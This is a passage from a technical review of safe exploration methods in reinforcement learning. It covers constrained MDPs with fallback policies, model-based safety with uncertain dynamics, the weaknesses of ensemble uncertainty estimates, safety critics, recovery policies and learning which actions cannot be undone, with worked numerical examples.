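The agent starts by following only the fallback policy. It estimates the cost of each action from its data and adds a penalty for uncertainty. It continues until this pessimistic estimate of the fallback policy's cost falls below the midpoint between the policy's true cost and the limit. For the delivery robot, the midpoint is 3.5. Policies that differ slightly from the fallback then also have pessimistic estimates below the limit of 5. Among the policies whose pessimistic cost estimates are below the limit, the agent chooses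 the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate.

The best policy may fail the cost test for a long time, so the agent could settle for a familiar policy that passes. Liu and colleagues prevent this by giving uncertain actions a larger reward bonus when the slack is small. The bonus is large enough that the chosen policy's estimated reward is at least the best policy's true reward. The agent therefore keeps trying policies whose reward it has overestimated, and learns from them.

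"Zero violation" here means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost of the agent's policy is within the limit in every episode. The δ covers the possibility that the agent's estimates are wrong, not luck within an episode. Because the limit applies to the expected cost, a trip that happens to cost 8 is not a violation if the policy's average is 5.

Let m be the slack, H the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and K the number of episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

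H³√(S³AK)/m + H⁵S³A/min(m, m²)

The second term comes mostly from the initial phase, which can last for about H⁴S³A/min(m, m²) episodes. For a robot with ten steps, 20 states and four actions, that is around 100 million trips with a slack of 3, and 32 billion with a slack of 0.1. These are worst-case figures, and a real robot may need far fewer trips, but they suggest how much a small slack can slow learning.

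Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, let the agent explore from the first episode. Their algorithm, S-OPS, uses the mixing calculation from the start of this section. The agent picks a promising policy, computes an upper bound on its cost, and follows it with the largest probability the calculation allows. For the delivery robot, this probability is 0.375 when the bound is 10, 0.75 when it is 6, and 1 when it is 5 or less. The method works even if the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, as long as the costs come from a fixed distribution. Every episode's expected cost is within the limit with probability at least 1 − 5δ.

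Both methods must be given a policy with slack. Stradi and colleagues cite a proof that without further assumptions, no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret while staying safe in every episode, even in a simple bandit. They consider it realistic to require a known policy because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no limit. For cases where a policy with slack exists but is unknown, both papers offer algorithms whose total violation stays below a constant, however long the run.

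Liu and colleagues let safe episodes offset unsafe ones in that total, whereas Stradi and colleagues add up only the violations, because avoiding a collision today does not repair the damage from a crash yesterday. This is a good argument, but it also counts against their own use of expected cost, under which a trip with no bumps can offset one with ten.

### Finding a better fallback policy

An agent whose fallback policy has little slack can avoid being held back for the whole run by first searching for a safer policy. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) does this with an algorithm called MA-OPS. The algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of the largest slack any policy could have and a pessimistic estimate of the slack of the policy it is testing. It stops searching once the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic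 one. During the search, it mixes each policy it tests with the original fallback policy to stay within the limit.

Suppose the delivery robot starts with a fallback policy with a cost of 4.9, and the safest possible policy has a cost of 2. The search then finds a policy with a cost of at most 3.5. With this as its new fallback, the robot can try a completely unknown policy with a probability of 23% instead of 2%.

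The table shows how the regret bounds depend on the number of episodes T, the known slack m and the largest attainable slack ρ, which is 3 in both numerical columns. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the MDP.

| Algorithm | Regret bound | m = 3, T = 1 million | m = 0.1, T = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | √T/m + 1/min(m, m²) | 334 | 10,100 |
| S-OPS, original analysis | √T/min(m, m²) | 333 | 100,000 |
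| S-OPS, Zuo and Stradi's analysis | √T/m | 333 | 10,000 |
| MA-OPS | √T/ρ + 1/(mρ) | 333 | 337 |

The second term in the bound for MA-OPS also grows with the cube of the number of states in the MDP. The same location at different steps counts as different states, so the robot with 20 locations and ten steps has about 200 states. The term is then around 10 billion when m = 0.1. The robot can't lose more than 10 per trip, so the bound isn't useful until after a billion trips.

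Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can improve on this bound's dependence on T, m and ρ, except by logarithmic factors. The first term comes from actions whose cost is very close to the limit. Suppose the best action's cost is either exactly at the limit or 0.001 above it, and the safest alternative's cost is 0.1 below the limit. With noisy measurements, the agent needs on the order of a million episodes to tell which is true. Until then, it has to use the alternative in about 1% of episodes to be sure of staying within the limit on average, or about 10,000 episodes in a million. If the best action was within the limit all along, the agent gave up reward in those 10,000 episodes unnecessarily.

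### Staying away from the limit

The algorithms so far keep a table of estimates for every state and action, which is impractical for a large problem. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, instead adjust the parameters of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network, in small steps. With one constraint, each step tries to increase

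expected reward + η·log(slack)

where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the slack goes to zero, so the policy has a strong incentive to stay away from the limit. Halving the slack doubles the effect of a given change in slack on the objective. The algorithm also limits the size of each step according to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining slack, so that one step can't carry the policy past the limit.

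With high probability, every policy the agent tries during learning has an expected cost within the limit. Many similar methods guarantee only that the policies they try meet the limit on average, or that the final policy does.

The stronger guarantee requires more data. Finding a policy within ε of the best takes a number of samples that grows as 1/ε⁶, compared with 1/ε⁴ for the best comparable method that meets the limit only on average. At ε = 0.1, that is 100 times as many, ignoring constants. Much of the difficulty arises when the policy is near the limit, where halving its margin below the limit can require 16 times as many samples for an equally accurate step. The proof also assumes that whenever the policy is close to the limit, some small change to its parameters would make it safer.

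In Ni and Kamgarpour's grid-world experiment, two competing algorithms also stayed safe, but only after their step sizes were tuned by hand. On a physical robot, that tuning could itself cause safety violations. Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm sets its step sizes from the data.

### Reverting to a prior policy during an episode

S-OPS chooses a policy at the start of an episode and follows it to the end, even if the episode is going badly. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that lets the agent switch to a fallback policy partway through. The fallback is a cautious prior policy, trained in a simulator or on existing data, that SOOPER has from the start.

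Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of what it would cost to take the action and then follow the prior policy. It takes the action only if

cost so far + γᵗ·Q(s, a) < d

where Q(s, a) is the prediction, γ is the discount factor, t is the step and d is the limit. Otherwise it reverts to the prior policy. The prediction comes from a learned model of the environment and includes a penalty wherever the model is uncertain.

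Suppose the limit is 5 and discounting is negligible. If the delivery robot has accumulated a cost of 1.5 and is predicted to accumulate 3.1 more, the total is 4.6 and it goes ahead. If the accumulated cost later reaches 2.5 and the predicted further cost is 2.7, the total is 5.2 and the prior policy takes over.

The agent plans its exploration inside the learned model. A simulated run ends when the agent would have to revert to the prior policy, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid reverting only when it can do better by itself. It also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Data from these visits make the model more accurate, so the agent has to revert less often.

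Wendl and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost is within the limit in every episode, and that regret is sublinear in the number of episodes. The guarantee requires the prior policy's expected cost from every state to be no higher than that of the best policy. This is a strong requirement, because exploration may take the agent to states the prior policy would never have reached. For example, a driving policy that is safe from the starting line may fail to recover from a skid at high speed.

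The proof also requires known Lipschitz constants and a known B, the limit on irregularity that Fiedler and colleagues say nobody knows how to obtain. In practice, SOOPER uses several neural networks and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. The experiments therefore test whether the approach is useful but don't test whether the theorem's assumptions hold.

On five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policy in an environment that behaved differently from the one where the agent then continued learning. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning on all five, and performed at least as well as any competing method that stayed within the limit. In further tests, it also stayed within the limit when it controlled a swinging pole from camera images, and when its prior policy came from two million recorded steps of a navigation task.

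Wendl and colleagues also trained a remote-controlled race car, which made 60 decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. Over five repetitions, the car ended up earning roughly twice the prior policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, since the car had to cope with real delays and an imperfect simulator. But the car learned over many separate attempts, and such a car can usually survive hitting a tyre. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets and limiting the probability of entering particular states as open problems.

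### Learning without leaving the safe region

An agent can avoid the risks of exploration altogether by collecting all its data with a policy that is already safe. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) uses a behaviour policy that stays inside a predefined safe region but acts partly at random. This policy doesn't have to be good at the task. The agent learns from the data which of the policy's usual actions lead to the most reward.

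The learned policy chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to

π_b(a|s)·exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

where π_b is the behaviour policy, Q is the estimated future reward and λ controls how closely the learned policy has to follow the behaviour policy. Suppose the behaviour policy takes one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, with estimated rewards of 1 and 2. At λ = 1, the learned policy takes the better action 23% of the time. At λ = 0.2, it does so 94% of the time.

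The formula discourages actions that the behaviour policy never takes but doesn't exclude them. Lim and colleagues give every discrete action a small positive probability in π_b to make the mathematics work. They note that this doesn't affect data collection, which uses the original behaviour policy. But the learned policy could choose a dangerous action that the behaviour policy never takes if the action's estimated reward were far too high, and the agent has no data on that action to correct the estimate.

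Lim and colleagues assume without proof that the behaviour policy is safe, and in practice they accept a small probability of unsafe states. They tested the method on a 16-square grid with holes and on balancing a pole on a cart. It learned policies that outperformed the behaviour policy on the grid. It also did well in most of the pole-balancing settings, but poorly where its estimate of the behaviour policy was inaccurate. The method suits tasks where a known safe controller already covers the useful behaviour. Unlike SOOPER, it cannot discover that a better route outside the region is also safe.

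### Bounded harm and smooth harm

Liaw and Plaut observe that methods with a fallback generally assume that harm per step has an upper limit and that the fallback policy has known slack. These assumptions let an agent explore with a known probability even if it can't tell which situations are dangerous. Their algorithm needs neither assumption, but it requires smoothness with a known Lipschitz constant. Its regret depends on how unfamiliar the inputs are, while the regret of fallback methods depends on the slack.

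A fallback method suits a company testing its website, because the company can lose at most a day's revenue in a day, has years of records for the current version, and can afford a bad day. Smoothness may be a poor assumption there, because changing one word in a headline can have a large effect. Smoothness is more plausible for a drone flying in a crosswind, but there may be no sensible upper limit on the loss.

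A designer can always create an upper limit by capping the cost, but this may hide the harm. If the delivery robot's cost is capped at 10, injuring someone counts the same as ten bumps. The mixing calculation would then allow the robot to risk an injury on 37.5% of trips.

An agent could also combine the two assumptions. In the earlier drone example, the loss from a flight is always smaller than the crosswind. If the limit on expected loss is 0.5, the drone could fly with probability 1/6 in a crosswind of 3 and 1/2,000 in a crosswind of 1,000. By making the probability inversely proportional to the distance from familiar inputs, it could keep its expected loss within the limit even when the average distance is infinite. But a single flight in a crosswind of 1,000 could still lose almost 1,000, so an owner who couldn't accept that loss would also need to limit the crosswinds the drone may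 fly in.

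## Restricting actions when a learned model is uncertain

SOOPER uses a learned model to decide when the agent should return to a prior policy. A learned model can also be the main safeguard. The agent learns to predict the effect of each action, tracks how wrong its predictions might be, and carries out only plans that are safe under every model it still considers plausible. This extends safe exploration from maps where the result of every move is known to continuous systems where the agent has to learn the dynamics (the rule that determines the next state).

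*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) gave an early algorithm of this kind with a proof of safety. The agent starts with a rough physical model and a policy that is stable near a target state, such as a pendulum standing upright. A Gaussian process estimates the rough model's errors. The agent also has a Lyapunov function, which gives every state a height, with the target at the bottom. If every step from inside a contour line leads downhill, the system stays inside the line and eventually reaches the target.

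Suppose a state has a height of 1, and the agent predicts that the next state will be at 0.7, give or take 0.4. The next state might be at 1.1, so the agent can't certify the current state. It can if more data reduce the possible error to 0.2. To get that data, the agent measures the actions whose outcomes are most uncertain, among those sure to keep it inside the certified region. The region grows as the errors shrink. In a simulation where the rough model underestimated the pendulum's mass and ignored friction, the region grew over 50 measurements and the pendulum never fell. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) compute confidence intervals for a whole planned trajectory and require it to end where a safe action will always be available.

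### Ignorance and chance

A model's predictions can be uncertain because the agent lacks data (epistemic uncertainty) or because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty). Suppose a delivery robot's stopping distance on a new floor has a standard deviation of 10 cm. After 100 stops, the robot can estimate the average to within about 1 cm, but individual stops still vary around that average by about 10 cm.

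Exploration reduces only the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, so an agent that seeks out uncertainty of any kind could spend its time observing random noise.

The usual way to separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of data is a probabilistic ensemble, as described in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026). Several neural networks learn from different resamplings of the data, and each predicts an average next state and a spread around it. The spread represents chance, and disagreement between the networks' averages represents lack of data.

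### Planning with a finite set of models

A plan is certain to meet a cost limit only if it does so under the worst plausible model, but a continuous system has infinitely many plausible models. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace them with a finite sample. Their algorithm, SBSRL, works in episodes of T steps and has a limit, d, on the expected cost of an episode:

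1. Before learning starts, draw M complete models at random from a Gaussian process centred on a rough prior model.
2. Before each episode, use the data so far to compute confidence intervals for the true dynamics, and clip every sampled model to fit inside them.
3. Consider only policies whose expected cost is at most d − Δ under all M models, where Δ is a safety margin. Among those that also pass through enough uncertainty, choose the one with the highest predicted reward.
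4. Run this policy for one episode and add the results to the data.
5. Stop when no policy that passes the cost test meets the uncertainty requirement. Return the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that pass the cost test.

The agent checks each model separately because averaging can hide a high cost under one model. With a limit of 5, SBSRL rejects a delivery policy whose cost is 2 under nine models and 9 under the tenth, even though its average cost is 2.7.

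The uncertainty requirement in step 3 replaces the exploration bonus that SOOPER adds to the reward. A bonus needs a weight, and a badly chosen weight makes the agent explore too much or too little. SBSRL's requirement has no effect when the most rewarding policy already visits enough unfamiliar states. If no safe policy can meet the requirement, the agent can stop exploring, because it already predicts the results of all safe policies well. The threshold still needs tuning, but in principle a poor choice affects only learning, not safety.

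### What the theorems require

Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the true expected cost is within the limit in every episode. The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that the designer knows B, the limit on irregularity from SafeOpt, which here applies to the gap between the prior model and the true dynamics. It also assumes that there is a policy that meets the cost limit with some slack under every model plausible at the start.

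The proof doesn't need the samples to include every danger. It needs one of them to be within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. A policy's expected costs under two models that close can differ by at most

Δ = ζ·√n·T²·C/σ

where n is the number of state variables, C is the largest cost per step and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the policy passes with this margin under all the samples, it passes under the close one, so it is safe in reality. The agent never has to know which sample that is.

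The margin has to be smaller than the initial policy's slack, which can make ζ tiny. Take a delivery robot with ten steps per trip, a cost of at most 1 per step, a slack of 3, two position coordinates and noise of 10 cm. One of its sampled models must then match the true dynamics to within about 2 mm everywhere. The number of samples that makes this likely is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ))))

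where exp(−φ(ζ)) is the probability that a random function from the Gaussian process, with the prior model subtracted, stays within ζ of zero everywhere. Suppose that this probability is one in a million and B is 2. With δ = 0.05, the robot needs about 160 trillion models. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. They use 30 with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks.

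A second theorem states that SBSRL stops after a finite number of episodes with a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best in a certain class. The number of episodes grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many. The class contains the policies that the agent could reach from an initial safe policy by gradual changes while staying within the cost limit by a margin throughout. The agent isn't expected to find a better policy that can be reached only through unsafe ones, just as SafeOpt's rover never crosses unsafe ground.

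### How often a small sample misses a danger

The theorem no longer applies with only 5 or 30 samples, and safety depends on sampling at least one model that predicts the danger. If an action is dangerous under 5% of the plausible models, the chance that ten independent samples include none of those models is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. It takes 59 samples to bring that chance below 5%.

| Number of samples | Chance of missing a danger present in 5% of models | In 1% of models | In 0.1% of models |
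|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 30 | 21% | 74% | 97% |
| 59 | 4.8% | 55% | 94% |
| 299 | Below 0.001% | 5.0% | 74% |

If the agent's beliefs are accurate, an action that is dangerous under 5% of its models has a 5% chance of being dangerous in reality, and a 3% chance of being dangerous and missed by all ten samples. But the agent also compares many policies. If 100 of them are each dangerous under 5% of the models, about 60 on average will appear safe in all ten samples, and the agent then picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Where risky shortcuts earn more, this choice favours policies whose dangers the samples missed.

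An agent that draws new models before every episode has more chances to miss a danger. With ten new samples each time and no new evidence about the danger, it has a 99% chance of missing it at least once in five episodes. In SBSRL's theory, the agent avoids this by keeping the same models throughout. If it redraws them, it has to divide the permitted failure probability among the episodes, which requires more samples.

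### Simulations and a race car

Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL with Gaussian processes on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. Over five random seeds, the agent stayed within the cost limit in every episode and earned close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both tasks, which is good evidence that checking several models helps.

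These runs didn't follow the theorem exactly, because the agent sampled each transition separately instead of following one complete model throughout. In a separate comparison, the version with fixed, complete models also had no violations. A version that drew new models every episode had a few small violations on the cart task.

For harder problems, Vignola and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with five neural networks, and they state that the theorems don't cover this version. On five simulated tasks with 25 runs each, it stayed within the limit in every episode. They also tested it on the kind of race car that Wendl and colleagues used to test SOOPER. The networks first learned from 25,000 recorded transitions of a safe but mediocre policy, about seven minutes of driving. In each of three repetitions, the car then learned for 75 episodes. It earned more reward than the original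 policy and stayed within a cost budget of 15. A version that used only the networks' average cost estimate had higher costs.

The cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions, and the budget allowed light contact with the tyres. Like SOOPER's, the theorem covers only expected cost.

### How far the safe zone can grow

An agent that explores only where its model is reliable learns mostly about places it can already predict. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study where such exploration ends. A more accurate model lets the agent certify a larger safe zone, and exploring that zone provides data that make the model more accurate. Eventually neither can improve the other, which Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium of safe exploration.

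Their model gives, for each state and action, a set of possible next states that must include the true one. It has no probabilities, because a strict guarantee has to cover unlikely outcomes too. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state is safe and every possible next state offers at least one action that is also in the zone. An agent that keeps to such a zone can go on safely forever. The algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), repeats two steps:

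1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Try every action in the zone and record its true result. Then use the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics to rule out possible results outside the zone.

Suppose a rover is near a cliff edge, which is at 5 metres, and one of its actions moves it forward by an uncertain distance. From 2 metres, it could end up anywhere between 2 and 4.5. From 3 metres, it could end up anywhere between 3 and 5.5, which includes positions past the edge, so the action is outside the zone there. The rover tries the action from 2 metres and stops at exactly 3. If the Lipschitz constant is 1.5, starting 1 metre further on can change the end position by at most 1.5 metres, so from 3 metres the rover can't go past 4.5. If it can stop or turn back from every position up to 4.5, the action is now safe from 3 metres and joins the zone.

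For the first step, SEE calculates how soon a violation could happen if the agent always chose the best action and the environment always produced the worst possible result. It assigns each state-action pair the value

G = γᴺ

where N is the number of steps before the violation and γ is the discount factor. A pair that could lead to a violation in three steps has a value of 0.729 when γ = 0.9. The feasible zone consists of the pairs with a value of 0, for which the agent can postpone a violation forever.

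Finding every result that the Lipschitz constant rules out is NP-hard, so SEE uses a simpler test. It deletes a possible result if that result is incompatible with every possible result of some other state-action pair. Yang and colleagues prove that the model never becomes less accurate and the zone never shrinks. With finitely many states and actions, the process must reach an equilibrium.

SEE was tested on three small simulated systems. The table compares each final zone with the largest zone an agent with a perfect model could certify.

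| System | Rounds until nothing changed | Share of the largest possible zone |
|---|---|---|
| Cart with adjustable acceleration | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 10 | 96% |

There were no violations, but Yang and colleagues built the initial model around the true dynamics, so the experiments didn't test whether it would be correct in practice. For the cart and the pendulum, they also gave the agent the exact dynamics near the centre. Without this information, the cart's zone reached only 0.04% of the maximum.

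The results were also extremely sensitive to the assumed Lipschitz constant. The cart's true constant is about 1.73. The agent still reached the full zone with an estimate of 1.90, but only 1% of it with an estimate of 2.00. As with SafeOpt, too high an estimate makes exploration stop early. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high estimate and lowering it until the zone is a reasonable size, without going below the true value. A user who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop lowering the estimate, because an estimate that is too low would also produce a larger zone.

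The equilibrium is useful mainly for describing what limits exploration. Sui and colleagues had already defined the largest set that SafeOpt could certify, but SEE explicitly accounts for the agent also learning what its actions do. The algorithm is practical only for small problems, such as the cart with its 6,355 state-action pairs, because its worst-case running time grows with the cube of the number of pairs.

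### When neural networks agree and are wrong

The guarantees in this section require the plausible models to include the true one or something close to it, which neural ensembles do not ensure. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that closely correlated networks give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong. Five such networks provide less information than five independent samples, so the chances of missing a danger are higher than in the table above.

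An ensemble can rank its errors well and still badly underestimate their size. Singh (2026, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*) tested a published ensemble of networks that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot. At 100 steps ahead, the rank correlation between the networks' disagreement and their error was 0.90, where 1 is perfect. But only 4.6% of errors were within one predicted standard deviation, while accurate estimates would give 68%. One reason is that the software feeds the networks' average prediction back to all of them at every step, which keeps their predictions from drifting apart. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the 4.6% rose to 33%.

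A robot can choose the more predictable of two routes if its uncertainty estimates rank them correctly, but safety limits depend on the size of the error. If the networks disagree by 5 cm but are wrong by 50 cm, a robot that plans to pass 20 cm from the stairs may fall down them. Singh could rescale the estimates to achieve 68% coverage at one standard deviation, but the same correction didn't give the right coverage at two standard deviations, and larger errors matter most for safety. The tests covered one robot and one gait.

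Ranking predictions by disagreement can also fail when the agent is in unfamiliar situations. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reported a correlation between disagreement and error of 0.678 on situations typical of the task and 0.027 on random ones. In *Biased Dreams* (2026), Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues found a possible reason in models that compress camera images into a short internal description. Over a long prediction, these models tend to drift back towards situations from their training data, so the networks agree again even though the prediction has moved away from what would really happen. Models that work directly with positions and speeds usually become visibly unstable instead, so their disagreement is a better warning.

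The most worrying evidence comes from *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026), which studied an ensemble that predicts from images how a simulated robot will push a block. Making the floor slippery raised the prediction error to 2.79 times its usual level but lowered disagreement among the ensemble's models to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate went off in only 2% of the slippery-floor runs. Changing the lighting, which doesn't affect the block's motion, raised disagreement by 13%.

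To find out why, Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier images in the model's input with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of motion. The predictions got no worse, even on the slippery floor. The networks had learned to ignore how the block was moving, probably because every training run had the same friction and the current image was nearly always enough. A change in friction therefore did not make their predictions disagree, and Khan and Šiljak argue that a more varied ensemble would have the same problem.

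This evidence comes from one task and three networks that had about 5% of the original model's training, although the original model also ignored motion. Training on floors with different friction would very likely solve this particular problem, but the agent would still be unprepared for changes in anything else that had stayed constant in training. An uncertainty estimate is supposed to detect such changes.

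### Replies to the objection

Frauenknecht and colleagues recommend using the model only where disagreement is below a threshold. A simulated run ends when it leaves this "certain area" or when small errors have accumulated for too long, and the agent treats leaving the area as a failure. Their review describes Dyna-SAuR, which uses such a model to train a filter that replaces dangerous actions with the nearest safe ones. Dyna-SAuR had about a hundredth as many failures as methods based on expected-cost limits, but it has no rigorous guarantee. Using ensembles this way is sensible because a threshold depends mostly on ranking, which they often do well. But a threshold wouldn't have helped on the slippery floor, where disagreement fell.

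Another approach is to measure the model's errors instead of relying on its own estimate of them. Suppose a delivery robot checks its predictions against 1,000 recorded stops that it didn't train on, and 95% of the errors are below 30 cm. It can then leave a margin of 30 cm, even when its networks agree closely. This is the basic idea of conformal prediction. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses such margins to check, at a chosen level of confidence, whether a system is likely to stay safe over a fixed number of steps. The margin is valid only while new errors resemble the recorded ones.

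*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) therefore updates the margin as the agent acts, and blocks actions that it can no longer show to be safe. Khan and Šiljak's results support this approach, since the gap between predicted and actual images roughly doubled on the slippery floor. But the gap widens only after the robot starts to slide, so the warning is useful only if the robot can survive the first slide.

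## Learning what is dangerous from failures that can be afforded

A robot that survives its first slide on a slippery floor can learn from it. Many researchers therefore no longer require zero failures. They let the agent fail where failure does little harm, usually in a simulator or a supervised practice period, and train it to predict failure from those examples. In settings where failure could do serious harm, the agent then avoids whatever it predicts to be dangerous. This avoids the Heaven or Hell problem because mistakes during practice are recoverable, but it works only if practice resembles the real task closely enough for the predictions to carry over.

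### Safety critics

In reinforcement learning, a critic is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow an action. A safety critic instead estimates the probability that a failure will follow. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train one using only a signal that is 1 after a catastrophic failure and 0 otherwise. They point out that such an agent has to fail a few times. Until it does, every example it has is labelled 0.

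An ordinary critic can be badly wrong about actions that are missing from its data. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore add a term to the training objective that raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers the estimated risk of actions in the recorded data. For familiar actions the two effects roughly cancel, so it is mainly unfamiliar actions that look riskier than they are. Before acting, the agent draws an action from its policy and accepts it if the estimated risk is at most

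ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V)

where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and V is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and V = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If the action fails the test, the agent draws again, up to 100 times, and if nothing passes it takes the least risky action it has found. It never has the option to abstain.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each new policy's chance of failure is at most

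χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the error in measuring V, Δ is the critic's average overestimate, δ limits how much one update can change the policy, and ε_C is the most that the new policy's actions can change the risk in any state. If γ = 0.99 and both δ and ε_C are 0.01, the last term is 14, which is useless as a bound on a probability. The critic has to overestimate by about 0.14 on average to cancel it. Another theorem limits the total number of failures to the order of √(SAT), for S states, A actions and T steps, provided χ shrinks over time. With 100 states, four actions and a million steps, that is 20,000 failures, ignoring constants. The total grows more slowly than the number of steps, but few owners could afford it if each failure destroyed a robot.

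On simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method reduced the rate of catastrophic failure by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Quite a few failures still occurred when χ was set to 0, because the critic is inaccurate early in training. The failure rate dropped below the permitted level after about 500 episodes.

### Recovery policies

A single policy that has to pursue reward and avoid failure may do both badly. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a task policy, which pursues reward and ignores danger, and a recovery policy, which tries only to lower the safety critic's risk estimate. The recovery policy takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above a threshold. The agent records the result of each takeover as if the task policy's proposal had caused it, so the task policy learns what its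 dangerous proposals lead to. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

The critic learns from examples of violations that somebody collects in advance. For most of the tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected them by placing the agent at random positions and steering it into the nearest obstacle.

| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 (simulated) | 8,000 | 455 |
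| Navigation 2 (simulated) | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze (simulated) | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Maze from camera images (simulated) | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Pulling out a block without toppling others (simulated) | 20,000 | 363 |
| The same with a moving obstacle (simulated) | 20,000 | 896 |
| Avoiding obstacles with a surgical robot (physical) | 6,000 | 649 |

After this preparation, the agent's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on the physical robot. This ratio excludes the violations in the table. On the block task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance. At the same rate, those steps would include about 18 violations.

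Violations continued for different reasons in different tasks. On the block task, at least 95% of them happened while the recovery policy was in control, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't avoid it. One cause may be that the critic discounts future violations. In one version, with a discount factor of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.35, a violation that is sure to happen in six steps counts as 0.38 and triggers the recovery policy, but one that is seven steps away counts as 0.32 and doesn't. On the physical robot, no violations happened while the recovery policy was in control, so the critic had failed to detect the danger each time.

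### Learning what cannot be undone

Safety critics need someone to define failure. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, instead look for irreversible actions, which an agent can learn about from the order of events. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a glass that falls off a table and shatters. In any recording, the glass on the table comes before the pieces on the floor. A rubber ball bounces back, so a picture of it on the table is equally likely to come before or after a picture of it on the floor.

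The agent takes pairs of observations from its own recordings, shuffles them and trains a neural network to put them back in order. Let φ be the probability that the agent gets back to a state after taking an action there, and let φ̄ be the estimated probability that, in a recorded pair, the state after the action came first. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

φ̄ ≥ φ/2

An estimate of 0.05, if accurate, therefore implies at most a 10% chance of return. But φ depends on how the agent behaves. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, undoing one particular push takes 17 moves. An agent that chooses at random among four moves would make that exact sequence about six times in 100 billion attempts, so the push would look irreversible in its recordings.

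The agent can either be penalized for actions that seem irreversible or be prevented from taking them. Grinsztajn and colleagues tested the second approach in a small world where grass turns brown for good if the agent steps on it. The agent learned to reach its goal without spoiling any grass, though it learned more slowly. But the network had first trained on recordings of a random policy, which must have spoiled some grass for the recordings to show that it doesn't recover. In a pole-balancing task, the network trained on random runs that lasted 20 steps on average. An agent then chose at random among the actions the network allowed and, with a suitable threshold, kept the pole up for all 50,000 steps. Two standard learning algorithms kept it up for at most 2,801.

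Reversibility is only a rough substitute for safety. Ferret estimates that about half of all Sokoban levels require at least one irreversible push, so an agent that refused to make any could not finish those levels. Penalizing irreversible pushes worked better there, because the agent could still make one when the reward was worth it. Reversibility also doesn't rule out harm along the way, and neither does Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that a rover can return home.

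### What has replaced these designs

*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the order-based method for considering only a fixed window of time and for applying one threshold to every situation. It replaces the network with a running estimate of how often the agent gets back within K steps, and adds an explicit rollback to an earlier state. The estimate is more direct, but the agent still has to take an action to find out whether it can return. Rollback is also much easier in software than in the physical world, where a robot may not be able to undo an action such as dropping a glass.

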